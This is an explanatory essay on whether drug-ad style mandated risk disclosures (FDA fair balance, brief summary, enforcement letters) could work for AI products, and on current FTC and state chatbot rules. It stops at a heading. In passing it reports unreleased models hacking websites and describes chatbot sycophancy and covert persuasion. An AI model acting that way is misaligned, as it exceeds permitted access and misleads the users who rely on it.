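# Mandated risk disclosures for AI products: the drug-advertising model and whether it would work

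## What a risk disclosure is and where an AI product could carry one

A mandated disclosure is information about a product that the law requires a seller to give buyers, users or the public. Examples include calorie counts on restaurant menus and the list of side effects in an American television advertisement for a prescription drug. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) have no similar duty in their advertisements. Whether they should have one depends on what a disclosure can do and for whom.

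During the Super Bowl in February 2026, the drug company Novo Nordisk ran a 90-second ad for the pill form of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. Celebrities wish for pills that would improve their parallel parking or help them rescue more kittens, and then the risks are read out, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo adds star-studded first Super Bowl spot to Wegovy pill's 'dramatic' rollout*. Side effects took up more than half of the ad, according to EMARKETER's *Novo Nordisk's Super Bowl play spotlights weight loss pill credibility*. At the average price reported by Fortune (2026), $8 million for 30 seconds, the airtime given to side effects would cost more than $12 million. Novo Nordisk had to include the risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug ads, and its *Basics of Drug Ads* explains that a broadcast ad that names a drug and its benefits must also state the drug's most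 important risks aloud.

Google advertised its chatbot, Gemini, in the same game. *Watch our new Gemini ad ahead of football's biggest weekend* (Chow, 2026) describes the ad, in which a mother and son upload photographs of the empty rooms in their new house and use Gemini to picture them furnished. No rule like the FDA's required the ad to also list things Gemini gets wrong. Amazon's ad for its Alexa+ chatbot joked about harm by having the actor Chris Hemsworth imagine ways it could hurt him.

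The usual economic case for a duty to disclose is that sellers know more about their products than buyers do and have little reason to volunteer the faults (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, *Disclosure*, 2014). Buyers could pay someone else to find the faults, but too few do, because others can copy an informed buyer's choice for free.

### What can go wrong for a user

A chatbot is a program that people use by talking to it. It runs on a language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* gives the example of "Harry", after which a model might predict "Styles" or "Potter". Companies add many other features, such as web search, but a likely continuation can still be false.

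That gap produces the best-known risk, hallucination, in which an AI system makes a plausible but false statement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

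Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. For example, a man describes a row with his sister to a chatbot, leaves out the worst thing he said, and reads in the reply that he has nothing to apologise for.

Emotional dependence is mainly a worry with companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal conversation. A teenager might talk to one every night and let her friendships lapse.

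Chatbots can also persuade. For instance, a campaign group could set one up to argue for its housing policy without disclosing that purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested something similar on British adults. A short conversation moved support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Another risk is the misuse of private data. People paste letters from their doctor into a chatbot without wondering who else might see them. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an example of interface design, reproduces a Gemini start page with the line "Chats are reviewed and used to improve Google AI."

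Users can guard against some of these risks more easily than others. A user who doubts a factual answer can look it up. Flattery is harder to guard against because, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out, people tend to prefer a sycophantic system to one that pushes back.

### Three places, three readers

A company could state these risks in its advertisements, on the screen while somebody is using the product, or in a technical document.

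An advertisement reaches buyers while they are still deciding whether to use the product, and a risk statement in it can correct the benefit claims as buyers read them. This is the reasoning behind fair balance, the US rule that a drug advertisement must present risks about as prominently as benefits. AI companies sometimes add fine print without such a rule. A Google advertisement from early 2025 showed Gemini writing that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption, which is far from true. Small type under the answer described Gemini as a creative writing aid whose output "is not intended to be factual," the technology site BGR reported. According to Fortune (2025), a Google executive denied that the figure was a hallucination, saying that Gemini draws on the web (a cheese website did have the same number), and Google corrected the advertisement.

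A disclosure on the screen is addressed to the user, usually as a warning label, which is a short risk statement on or beside the product. An example is Gemini's "can make mistakes" line, which advises users to double-check. The big advantage of a label is that it appears while the user can still check the answer before relying on it. Its weakness is that people who consult a chatbot about a booking or a symptom are busy trying to get something done, and Blanchard and colleagues note that they are not there to assess the system's accuracy. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* gives a fuller caution, advising users not to rely on answers as medical, legal or financial advice, but users have to go and find it.

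A technical document is for specialists, such as engineers who build on the model, outside researchers, regulators and perhaps a few journalists. The main kinds are the model card, in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and the longer system card that leading AI companies publish when they release a model. These documents can include detail that would not fit in a banner. The nearest equivalent for drugs is the prescribing information, but a doctor interprets that text for the patient, and most chatbot users have nobody to do this for them.

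A company's marketing can undo its disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets the system, and that marketing a tool as reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked. A disclosure duty that covered only what appears on the screen would not apply to that marketing.

### From noticing to acting

Research on warnings treats a warning as the start of a series of steps. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter of the FDA's guide to communicating risk, uses psychologist William McGuire's sequence, which runs from exposure through comprehension and agreement to action. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) write in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that the process can stop at any stage. Four steps matter most for a risk disclosure.

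People have to notice a risk disclosure, and its size and position matter a lot. Drinkers are more likely to notice the warning on a bottle when it fills a larger area and stands apart from other text. But noticing a warning isn't enough. One error Andrews lists is that designers of warnings treat a person's memory of seeing a warning as memory of its message.

People have to understand a risk disclosure for it to work. Disclosures of ten words or fewer do better in comprehension tests than longer ones. General advice such as "consult your doctor" does worse than specific information. It is hard to write a disclosure that is both short and specific, because specific information usually takes more words.

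For a risk disclosure to work, users have to believe that it applies to them. Frequent drinkers are likely to know the alcohol warning but find it less believable than occasional drinkers do. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect something similar happens with flattery by chatbots. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, so each user may assume that a general warning about "users" doesn't apply to them.

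Finally, they have to act on it, and somebody has to specify the right action. After a drug advertisement, that might be asking the doctor a question. With a chatbot, it might be checking an answer or keeping the doctor's letter out of the conversation. For false answers, Blanchard and colleagues split this last step into skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification. So when an experiment finds that a warning changed nothing, we often cannot tell whether people missed the warning, dismissed it, or tried to check and failed.

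People drop out of a chain like this quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the people who reach each step get past it. After four steps, only about a quarter of the audience (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24) has changed its behaviour, even though most people got past each step they reached. But Andrews cites a meta-analysis that pooled results from 15 studies, with 79 experimental conditions, and found that warnings increased safe behaviour overall. Compliance varied widely, and in a few cases the warning backfired.

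### The route through the seller

A disclosure can also do good even if few readers act on it, because having to publish a fact can lead the seller to change the product.

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) call one version of this the action cycle. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research they cite found that restaurants with high grades took in more money and those with a C took in less. Hygiene then improved across the county, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The cycle depends on customers, because owners have a reason to improve hygiene only if customers see the grades and avoid restaurants with a C.

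Loewenstein and colleagues find that in many cases disclosure hardly affects the people who receive it but has a large effect on those who must make it, which they call the telltale heart effect. For example, a federal rule requiring employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals appears to influence employers' decisions more than employees', and to have more influence where a union can interpret the information. If this holds for AI, a technical document with a few dozen readers might matter more than a banner that millions see.

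Disclosure can also make sellers behave worse. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to act on it, and an AI company that displays a warning could come to think it has dealt with the problem. Andrews says that warnings cannot make up for flaws in a product's design.

A risk disclosure can "work" in several senses, so each use of the word needs a definite meaning. People may notice the statement, understand it, take it to apply to themselves, or act differently, or the seller may change the product. Every claim about disclosure, for drugs or for AI, needs testing against these steps one at a time, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

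### A warning, a number and an identity notice

Arguments about AI disclosure often run together three kinds of statement that have little in common.

An identity notice tells people that they are dealing with a machine, but it doesn't describe any risk. Ibrahim and colleagues used the wording "This chatbot is AI, not human" in their experiment. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a notice of this kind since 2 August 2026. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8% of the people who saw a prominent AI label could recall it afterwards. The chatbot shifted their views by 13.1 points, against 12.6 for people who saw no label. The label probably made little difference because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, already knew that they were talking to an AI.

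A warning names a possible harm without saying how often it occurs. The standard warning about false answers is "May make mistakes." For sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Warnings can be much more specific. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared a general caution, that language models can sound confident and may present one side of an issue, with a version that added that this AI had instructions to persuade the reader to agree, or disagree, on a named question. The added statement is a fact about the current conversation rather than a possibility about chatbots in general.

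A quantified fact gives a rate, such as "wrong in 12 of 100 questions about medicines" (an invented figure). Its main advantage is that somebody can check it and penalise a company that misstates it. Nobody can penalise a company for misstating "may make mistakes", because that is true of every chatbot on the market. A company that halves its error rate can keep showing the same warning, and so can a competitor whose product is five times worse, so the warning gives buyers no reason to prefer either product and gives neither company a reason to improve. Fung and colleagues similarly note that older US mandates such as "keep out of the reach of children" aimed to change what people did but did not supply facts from which people could make their own choices.

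In practice, notices mix these kinds of disclosure. The sycophancy banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested opens with "This chatbot is AI" before giving the warning. In Chow's post about the Super Bowl advertisement, the notice beside the button that plays the article aloud reads "This content is generated by Google AI. Generative AI is experimental". The first sentence is an identity notice, and the second is almost a warning. If a law requires "disclosure" without saying which kind, companies will probably choose the cheapest one.

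Numbers are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. Andrews describes a food label that gave the grams of fat per serving and added that the FDA considered the amount high, because few shoppers know whether 14 grams is a lot. For a chatbot, readers would need to know which questions the 12 wrong answers came from and whether 12 is good or bad for that kind of product.

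## How US law puts a drug's risks next to its benefits

Novo Nordisk had to read out Wegovy's risks during the Super Bowl because of a duty Congress created in 1962, about two decades before drug companies began advertising to patients. Section 502(n), which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that year, requires every prescription drug ad to give information "in brief summary relating to side effects, contraindications and effectiveness". A contraindication is a circumstance, such as pregnancy or a past stroke, in which a patient should not take the drug. Congress left the details to the FDA, which issued its first regulations in 1963. According to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), those regulations required an ad to put risks reasonably close to benefits and give them the same relative prominence. The FDA added provisions for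 television and radio in 1969. When companies tried out direct-to-consumer advertising (ads aimed at patients rather than doctors) in the early 1980s, the agency confirmed that the existing rules covered it.

Patients therefore received a form of disclosure that was not designed for them. The FDA's later changes have mostly been attempts to make it work for people without medical training.

### What the regulation requires

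Section 202.1 of the FDA's *21 CFR Part 202* requires a drug ad to carry a detailed statement called the brief summary, unless an exception applies. The brief summary must disclose "each specific side effect and contraindication" in the drug's labeling, the official text that the FDA approves. A company can't shorten the list by grouping harms. For example, it can't write "blood dyscrasias" in place of three separate blood disorders unless the approved labeling allows that. In a magazine, the brief summary is often the page of small type after the glossy page.

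The fair balance rule governs how an ad presents a drug's risks relative to its benefits. An ad that describes the benefits in more depth than the law requires must balance them with the risks, and a company meets this requirement if its risk information is "comparable in depth and detail with the claims for effectiveness or safety". An ad may also be misleading if it doesn't present the risks with a "prominence and readability reasonably comparable" to those of the benefits, taking into account typography, layout, contrast and white space. An ad with three trial results in large type and one grey line about liver damage could therefore be misleading even if every word is true.

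The duty also covers the whole ad, so a true statement of risks in one place does not correct a misleading claim in another. A drug company could not have relied on the kind of small print that Google put under its false figure for Gouda.

The regulation then lists 33 ways an ad is, or may be, misleading. Several concern statistics. A company may not present animal results as clinically significant when nobody has shown that they are, and it may not misuse a finding of "no significant difference" to claim that two drugs work equally well.

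Broadcast ads follow different rules because a page of small type does not fit into a television ad. Their soundtrack must include a major statement of the drug's main side effects and contraindications. They must also contain the full brief summary, unless the company makes "adequate provision" for viewers to get the approved labeling elsewhere. That exception has been in the regulation since 1969, but broadcasters and drug companies got little use from it until the FDA explained in 1997 how to satisfy it. A company could refer viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print ad running at the same time and their own doctor. In *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins credits this guidance with making television drug advertising commercially viable.

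Some ads are exempt from these requirements. A reminder ad names a drug but doesn't say what it is for or recommend a dose. It may give the ingredients and the price, but it may not make any claim about the drug. Companies may not run reminder ads, other than pure price ads, for a drug whose labeling has a boxed warning about a serious hazard. A disease-awareness ad describes a condition without naming a drug. FDA (2024) slides for a webinar on drug promotion list such ads separately from product-claim communications, and only product claims need fair balance. The duty therefore applies when an ad combines a product's name with what it does. By that test, Google's Super Bowl ad, in which a named chatbot furnished a house, would be a product-claim ad.

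### The 2023 rule on presentation

An ad can include every required risk and still bury them, for instance by having a narrator race through the list while a puppy runs across the screen. In 2007 Congress responded by requiring television and radio ads to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The FDA proposed standards for this in 2010 and finished them in November 2023. It blamed the delay largely on emergencies, from Ebola to COVID-19, that drew staff away. The final rule has five standards:

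- The major statement uses language that consumers can readily understand.
- Its audio is at least as easy to understand as the rest of the ad, in volume, articulation and pace.
- On television, text appears at the same time as the speech and repeats it word for word, either in full or in its key phrases.
- Viewers can read that text easily, given its size, font, contrast and position.
- While the risks run, the ad contains no sounds or pictures that are likely to interfere with understanding them.

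Companies had to comply by 20 November 2024. The rule changed how they present the major statement but not its content. The FDA estimated the cost at $31.1 million a year, with a range of $14.9 million to $47.2 million. The $31.1 million is about 0.7% of the $4.58 billion that companies spent on television drug ads in 2020.

The agency described the rule's benefits but did not quantify them. It expected the rule to help people notice, attend to and understand a drug's risks, which are only the early steps between seeing a warning and acting on it. Its evidence included its own Distraction Study, which supported presenting text and audio together but did not support every concern about distracting pictures.

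### One minute of television

Suppose that a company makes a 60-second television ad for an invented migraine pill, Migralto.

The ad opens with eight seconds of a woman lying in a dark bedroom while a narrator talks about migraine. If it then told viewers to see a doctor and ended, it would be a disease-awareness ad and would not need a risk statement.

At second 8 the name Migralto fills the screen. The drug's generic name must appear with it, in letters at least half as large. The company could avoid disclosing the risks by cutting the bedroom scene and running the name alone as a reminder ad, but that would tell viewers very little.

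From second 10 to second 28, the narrator says that Migralto relieves migraine pain in adults. Because the ad makes this claim, it must also include a risk statement. The claim has to match a use in the approved labeling, and if the label restricts the drug to some patients, the ad has to make that clear. During the narration, the woman, now out of bed, is dancing at a wedding. If the trials measured only pain, the FDA may object that this scene implies that the drug also makes patients happier.

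The major statement runs from second 28 to second 50: "Do not take Migralto if you have had a heart attack or stroke, or have uncontrolled high blood pressure. Migralto can cause a heart attack. Get emergency help for chest pain. Tell your doctor about all your medicines, including antidepressants. Common side effects are nausea, dizziness and tiredness." A narrator can read these 50 or so words in 22 seconds at an ordinary pace. The key phrases appear on the screen as the narrator says them, in type that stands out from the background. The narrator can't speed up or mumble, and the wedding band can't play over the warnings.

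From second 50 to second 56, the ad makes adequate provision by giving a website and a phone number, mentioning a magazine ad and suggesting that viewers ask a doctor. The website has the complete labeling, including the rarer side effects, the dosage and the trial results. The last four seconds show the logo and a slogan, "Get your day back". The FDA can also hold the slogan against the company if it overstates what the drug does.

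Section 202.1 sets no minimum number of seconds for the risks, and advertisers have no general duty to say how often each side effect happens. A viewer learns that Migralto can cause a heart attack but not whether this happened to one patient in 50 or one in 50,000. So the best-known model of mandated risk disclosure mostly produces specific warnings, and anyone who wants the numbers has to read the label.

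### How the FDA enforces the rules

The FDA doesn't normally approve ads before they run. It can require prior approval in the rare case where it has told a company to publicise a little-known risk of death or serious harm and the company has failed to plan how to do so. Companies still have to submit their ads to the agency, and in 2020 they submitted 564 new television ads. They may also ask the agency to comment on a draft. If an ad breaks the rules, the drug becomes "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

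The FDA usually enforces these rules with a letter from its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion. An untitled letter describes the violations and asks the company to fix them, while a warning letter is more serious. *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a dispute that involved both. In January 2026 the FDA sent Altor BioScience an untitled letter about misleading claims for how well its drug Anktiva works, and in March it sent Altor's parent company, ImmunityBio, a warning letter about Anktiva's promotion.

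In these letters the FDA judges an ad by its net impression, which is what an ordinary person takes away from the whole ad rather than from its separate sentences. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* lists music, pacing, emotional storytelling and the order of scenes among the things that can affect that impression. *Don't Stop Me Now*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's review of letters from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that the FDA repeatedly acknowledged a company's qualifying language and objected to the ad anyway. The agency also criticised ads that included extra risks in the on-screen text but not in the narration.

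For years, a company that broke these rules was unlikely to hear from the FDA. The agency's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), says enforcement letters fell from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. The law firm Latham & Watkins counts five untitled letters in 2024.

That changed on 9 September 2025, when *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (Trump, 2025) told HHS to require ads to include more risk information and told the FDA to enforce the existing law. On the same day, the FDA (2025) wrote to drug companies, "You are hereby directed to remove any noncompliant advertising". That letter was to go to thousands of companies, and the government also announced more than 100 enforcement letters about particular promotions.

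Covington found only four untitled letters posted in the last quarter of 2025 and ten in the second quarter of 2026. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, had counted 21 for the year by 28 July. That is a pace of about 36 a year, below the more than 50 that Latham & Watkins expected for 2026. Thirty-six letters would be roughly seven times the figure for 2024, but still few compared with the hundreds of new ads that companies submit.

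A January 2026 television ad for Novo Nordisk's Wegovy pill was an early target, and the FDA sent the company an untitled letter about it on 5 February. The ad called the drug the first and only pill of its kind approved for weight loss. The FDA objected that the ad's claims together misled viewers into thinking the pill was better than injected rivals (Al-Faruque, *FDA cites Novo Nordisk for airing misleading Wegovy ad*, 2026). The company had tested the pill against a placebo, not against the injections. The FDA also objected to the phrases "live lighter" and "a way forward" because they implied emotional benefits beyond weight loss (Bloomberg Law, *Novo's Obesity Pill TV Ad Includes Misleading Claims, FDA Says*, 2026). A rule that covered only factual statements would have missed these phrases, because neither is false in the way a wrong number is.

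Three weeks later the FDA sent the company another letter, about an ad for its diabetes injection Ozempic. Regulatory Focus' *FDA cites Novo Nordisk again* reports that the agency thought the ad overstated how well the drug works and misled viewers about who could take it.

Lawyers have found other letters less impressive. In July the FDA objected to convenience claims in a video about an inhaled drug for cystic fibrosis. Levy and Koblitz, who write about FDA law, called that month's letters "filler" to meet whatever internal quota the agency might have. They may be right, and the number of letters is a poor measure of whether ads have become less misleading.

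### The plan to end adequate provision

The September 2025 announcements also included a plan to abolish adequate provision. Broadcast ads would then have to contain the full brief summary and could no longer leave it to a website. The government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 lists the proposal as "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", due for publication in December 2026. A final rule would follow in mid-2027, according to News/Media Alliance's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*.

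The FDA does not appear to have published the proposal as of early December 2026. On 11 November, *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026) described it as "still in the early stages". The agency often misses the dates in these agendas, so the December date is only a target.

HHS calls adequate provision a "loophole" because it lets a company put safety information somewhere other than the ad. The department says broadcast drug ads were rare before 1997 because reading out the risks took so long. They multiplied afterwards, and HHS blames them for confusing patients, creating demand for drugs that people don't need and wasting public money. It cites a study in which exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised low-risk patients' odds of starting one by 16 to 22%.

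This argument has two problems. HHS says that the FDA "established" the loophole in 1997, but the exception was already 28 years old, and the FDA had only explained how to use it. More importantly, the statin study is evidence that drug ads affect what doctors prescribe, but not that requiring a longer list of risks would undo that effect, unless the requirement led companies to stop running ads.

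Many people in the industry expect that. Latham & Watkins say the brief summary for many drugs is several pages of dense safety information. If it came to 1,500 words, the narrator of the Migralto ad would need ten minutes to read it at 150 words a minute, which would cost $160 million at the Super Bowl price of $8 million for 30 seconds. Ordinary airtime is far cheaper, but few companies would buy ten minutes of it to recite side effects. Jason Cober, who spent 18 years in the FDA's drug promotion office, told Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, that a drug with very few risks might still fit into a standard ad but that most would not. The FDA says the rule is not a ban, but in its own agenda the agency predicts "a decrease or cessation of product advertising" (quoted by Zywicki) and puts the annual cost above $100 million.

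Critics also doubt that a full list of risks would inform anyone. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, point out that broadcast ads already state the key risks. They also quote earlier FDA advice on consumer print ads, in which the agency recommended concentrating on the most important risks and strongly advised against copying the label's risk sections word for word. Print readers can take their time, so an exhaustive list seems unlikely to work better when read aloud.

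Much therefore depends on what the FDA would count as a brief summary on television, which it has not settled in public. If the agency accepts a short version like the one it once recommended for print, companies could probably tolerate somewhat longer ads. If it requires every risk in the label, the forecasts of a de facto ban look right for most drugs. Lawyers already expect a free-speech challenge. Some opponents of drug advertising would prefer an explicit ban, which the consumer group Public Citizen requested in July 2026, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

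### What the disclosure rests on

The advertiser had to take the 22 seconds of risks in the Migralto ad from the drug's label. Before a company can sell a new drug, the FDA approves a label that sets out its uses, side effects and contraindications. The ad may not suggest any use outside that label. If Congress imposed fair balance on chatbots tomorrow, their makers would have no approved label to copy. Each company would have to decide what its product is for and what its main dangers are, and a regulator would have little to check the ad against.

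The label, in turn, is based on trials. Under the FDA regulation, a company can't claim that a drug is safer or more effective than "substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience" has shown. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies in patients. When the narrator says that nausea is common, the statement is based on a count of the people who felt sick.

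Doctors provide another safeguard. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) explains that the label addresses health professionals because the law requires professional supervision for prescription drugs. A viewer who missed the major statement still can't buy Migralto without seeing a doctor, who should know about the risk of heart attack. But this safeguard is limited. The FDA notes that doctors have limited time with each patient, and that patients decide for themselves whether to fill a prescription and keep taking the drug. HHS cites research in which doctors prescribed advertised drugs that patients had asked for, even though in many cases the doctors were ambivalent about whether the drug was appropriate.

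Finally, the regulation depends on FDA staff reviewing the ads. It was no more lenient in 2023 than in the late 1990s, but the FDA used it much less, and the letters had almost stopped. The agency said in 2025 that it would start using AI tools to review drug ads, and the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory suggests that this may be one reason the letters of early 2026 came so quickly.

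## What AI sellers must tell the public today

AI companies have no equivalent of the FDA and no approved label to copy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices their advertisements under the same general law that covers ordinary products such as mattresses. Some states have added duties for companion chatbots, and the European Union has its own rule on what chatbot users must be told.

### What the law on deception catches

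Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC, like the FDA, judges an advertisement by its net impression, so a company can't correct a false headline in small print. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

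Advertisers need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises its chatbot as being as good as an accountant at tax questions must already have a reasonable basis for saying so, and if it claims that tests prove this, it must have those tests.

The FTC used this requirement against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the agency said that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing, slightly better than chance. It also used the requirement against DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and write to past subscribers about the limits of its legal features.

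Both companies got into trouble over what they had promised, which is typical of the FTC's work on AI before 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes that work as largely concerned with deceptive claims about what AI systems can do. If DoNotPay had advertised "a chatbot that drafts legal letters" without mentioning its mistakes, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

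### Half-truths and silence

The law does cover half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Suppose a companion app advertises that psychologists helped design it but doesn't mention that the same psychologists advised against letting teenagers use it. The FTC could treat the ad as deceptive even though every word of it is true.

The law treats complete silence differently. The leading case, from 1984, concerned tractors made by International Harvester. Opening the fuel cap on a hot tractor could send up a jet of gasoline, which burned several drivers and killed one. The company knew about the danger for years before it warned owners effectively. The FTC decided that this silence was unfair but not deceptive. It reasoned that buyers may have countless mistaken beliefs, and that a seller who has said nothing on a subject can't have a duty to correct them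 all.

Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the product's benefits or by benefits to competition. If a chatbot gives false answers, the company could argue that users can avoid the injury by checking them. That argument is weaker for sycophancy or emotional dependence, because a user who is becoming dependent may not notice. Even when the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, the company gets an order and faces fines if it violates that order.

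So general advertising law strongly discourages AI companies from exaggerating but gives them only a weak reason to disclose their products' faults. Several states are now testing how weak that reason is by suing OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida sued the company, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT aggressively "while concealing serious risks", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In October a group of states filed similar suits. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight states are suing under their own consumer protection laws, and that they claim OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI points to the protections for children that it has built into the product.

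The claim about testing is essentially a half-truth argument, so it relies on OpenAI having talked about safety. If the states win, companies could respond by disclosing more about their risks, but they could also talk less about safety, which would be cheaper and would leave users knowing less than before. Under a fair balance rule, companies couldn't avoid disclosure by staying quiet about safety, because the rule applies whenever an ad claims a benefit.

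The FTC also began a consumer protection investigation of the large AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Each is more than 50 pages long. Most of the attention has gone to the questions about security incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, but the FTC also requested marketing materials, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Such investigations can lead to a lawsuit or end without any action.

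The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its model away from the answers they reasonably expect, and that it may be able to avoid this by truthfully stating the model's aims. A company that trained its chatbot to favour one side of an argument would then have a reason to tell users. But the proposal mainly targets state laws, particularly Colorado's, that the FTC thinks push companies into such steering. It creates no general duty to describe what a model gets wrong.

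### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

State legislatures have been more active than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The laws that have passed mostly concern companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve states. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

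All twelve laws require the provider to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI system. They also require a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring them to crisis services. The laws otherwise vary a good deal. For example, Washington requires providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors.

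The laws also define companion chatbots differently. Most cover only systems that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over many conversations. New York's definition includes remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Under the narrower definitions, a company can dispute whether its general-purpose chatbot is a companion. Every law except Hawaii's exempts bots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service, or bots with some other narrow function.

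The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires the operator of an AI companion to notify the user at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice must state, in speech or writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". A woman who opens her companion at 4 p.m. and is still talking to it at 10:30 therefore gets the notice at 4, 7 and 10. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day, so if she closes the app and returns before midnight, the operator doesn't have to repeat it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

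California's law took effect in January 2026 and is less demanding for adults. The operator has to give the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies give the notice anyway, because users can sue. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always give the notice, and must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Researchers have begun to test whether reminders like these help.

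People injured because an operator breaks the California law can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to *SB 243 (Padilla)*, a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis written before the bill passed. These remedies give companies more to fear than New York's penalties do in one respect, since injured people can sue even if the attorney general doesn't act.

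The California Legislature's *Cal SB243 Companion Chatbots* also requires something closer to a risk warning. Operators must disclose, on the app, the website or wherever else people use the product, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". A parent who reads this doesn't learn which minors, what might happen to them, or what to watch for. The invented Migralto ad, by contrast, had to name heart attacks and the patients who should not take the pill. The chatbot warning is also identical for every product, like "may make mistakes".

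The same law requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must include how many times operators referred users to crisis services, and the office must post the data online. Parents choosing an app are unlikely to look there. The figure would also be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a chatbot attracts people in distress or that it is good at detecting them.

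Other state rules forbid a claim instead of requiring one. Several of the twelve laws bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, and Tobey and colleagues count at least eight more state laws on mental health bots with similar restrictions. Colorado extends the ban to dietitians and lawyers. Legislators have also started to regulate the product directly. In October, New York banned a list of chatbot features for minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

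### Who gets left out

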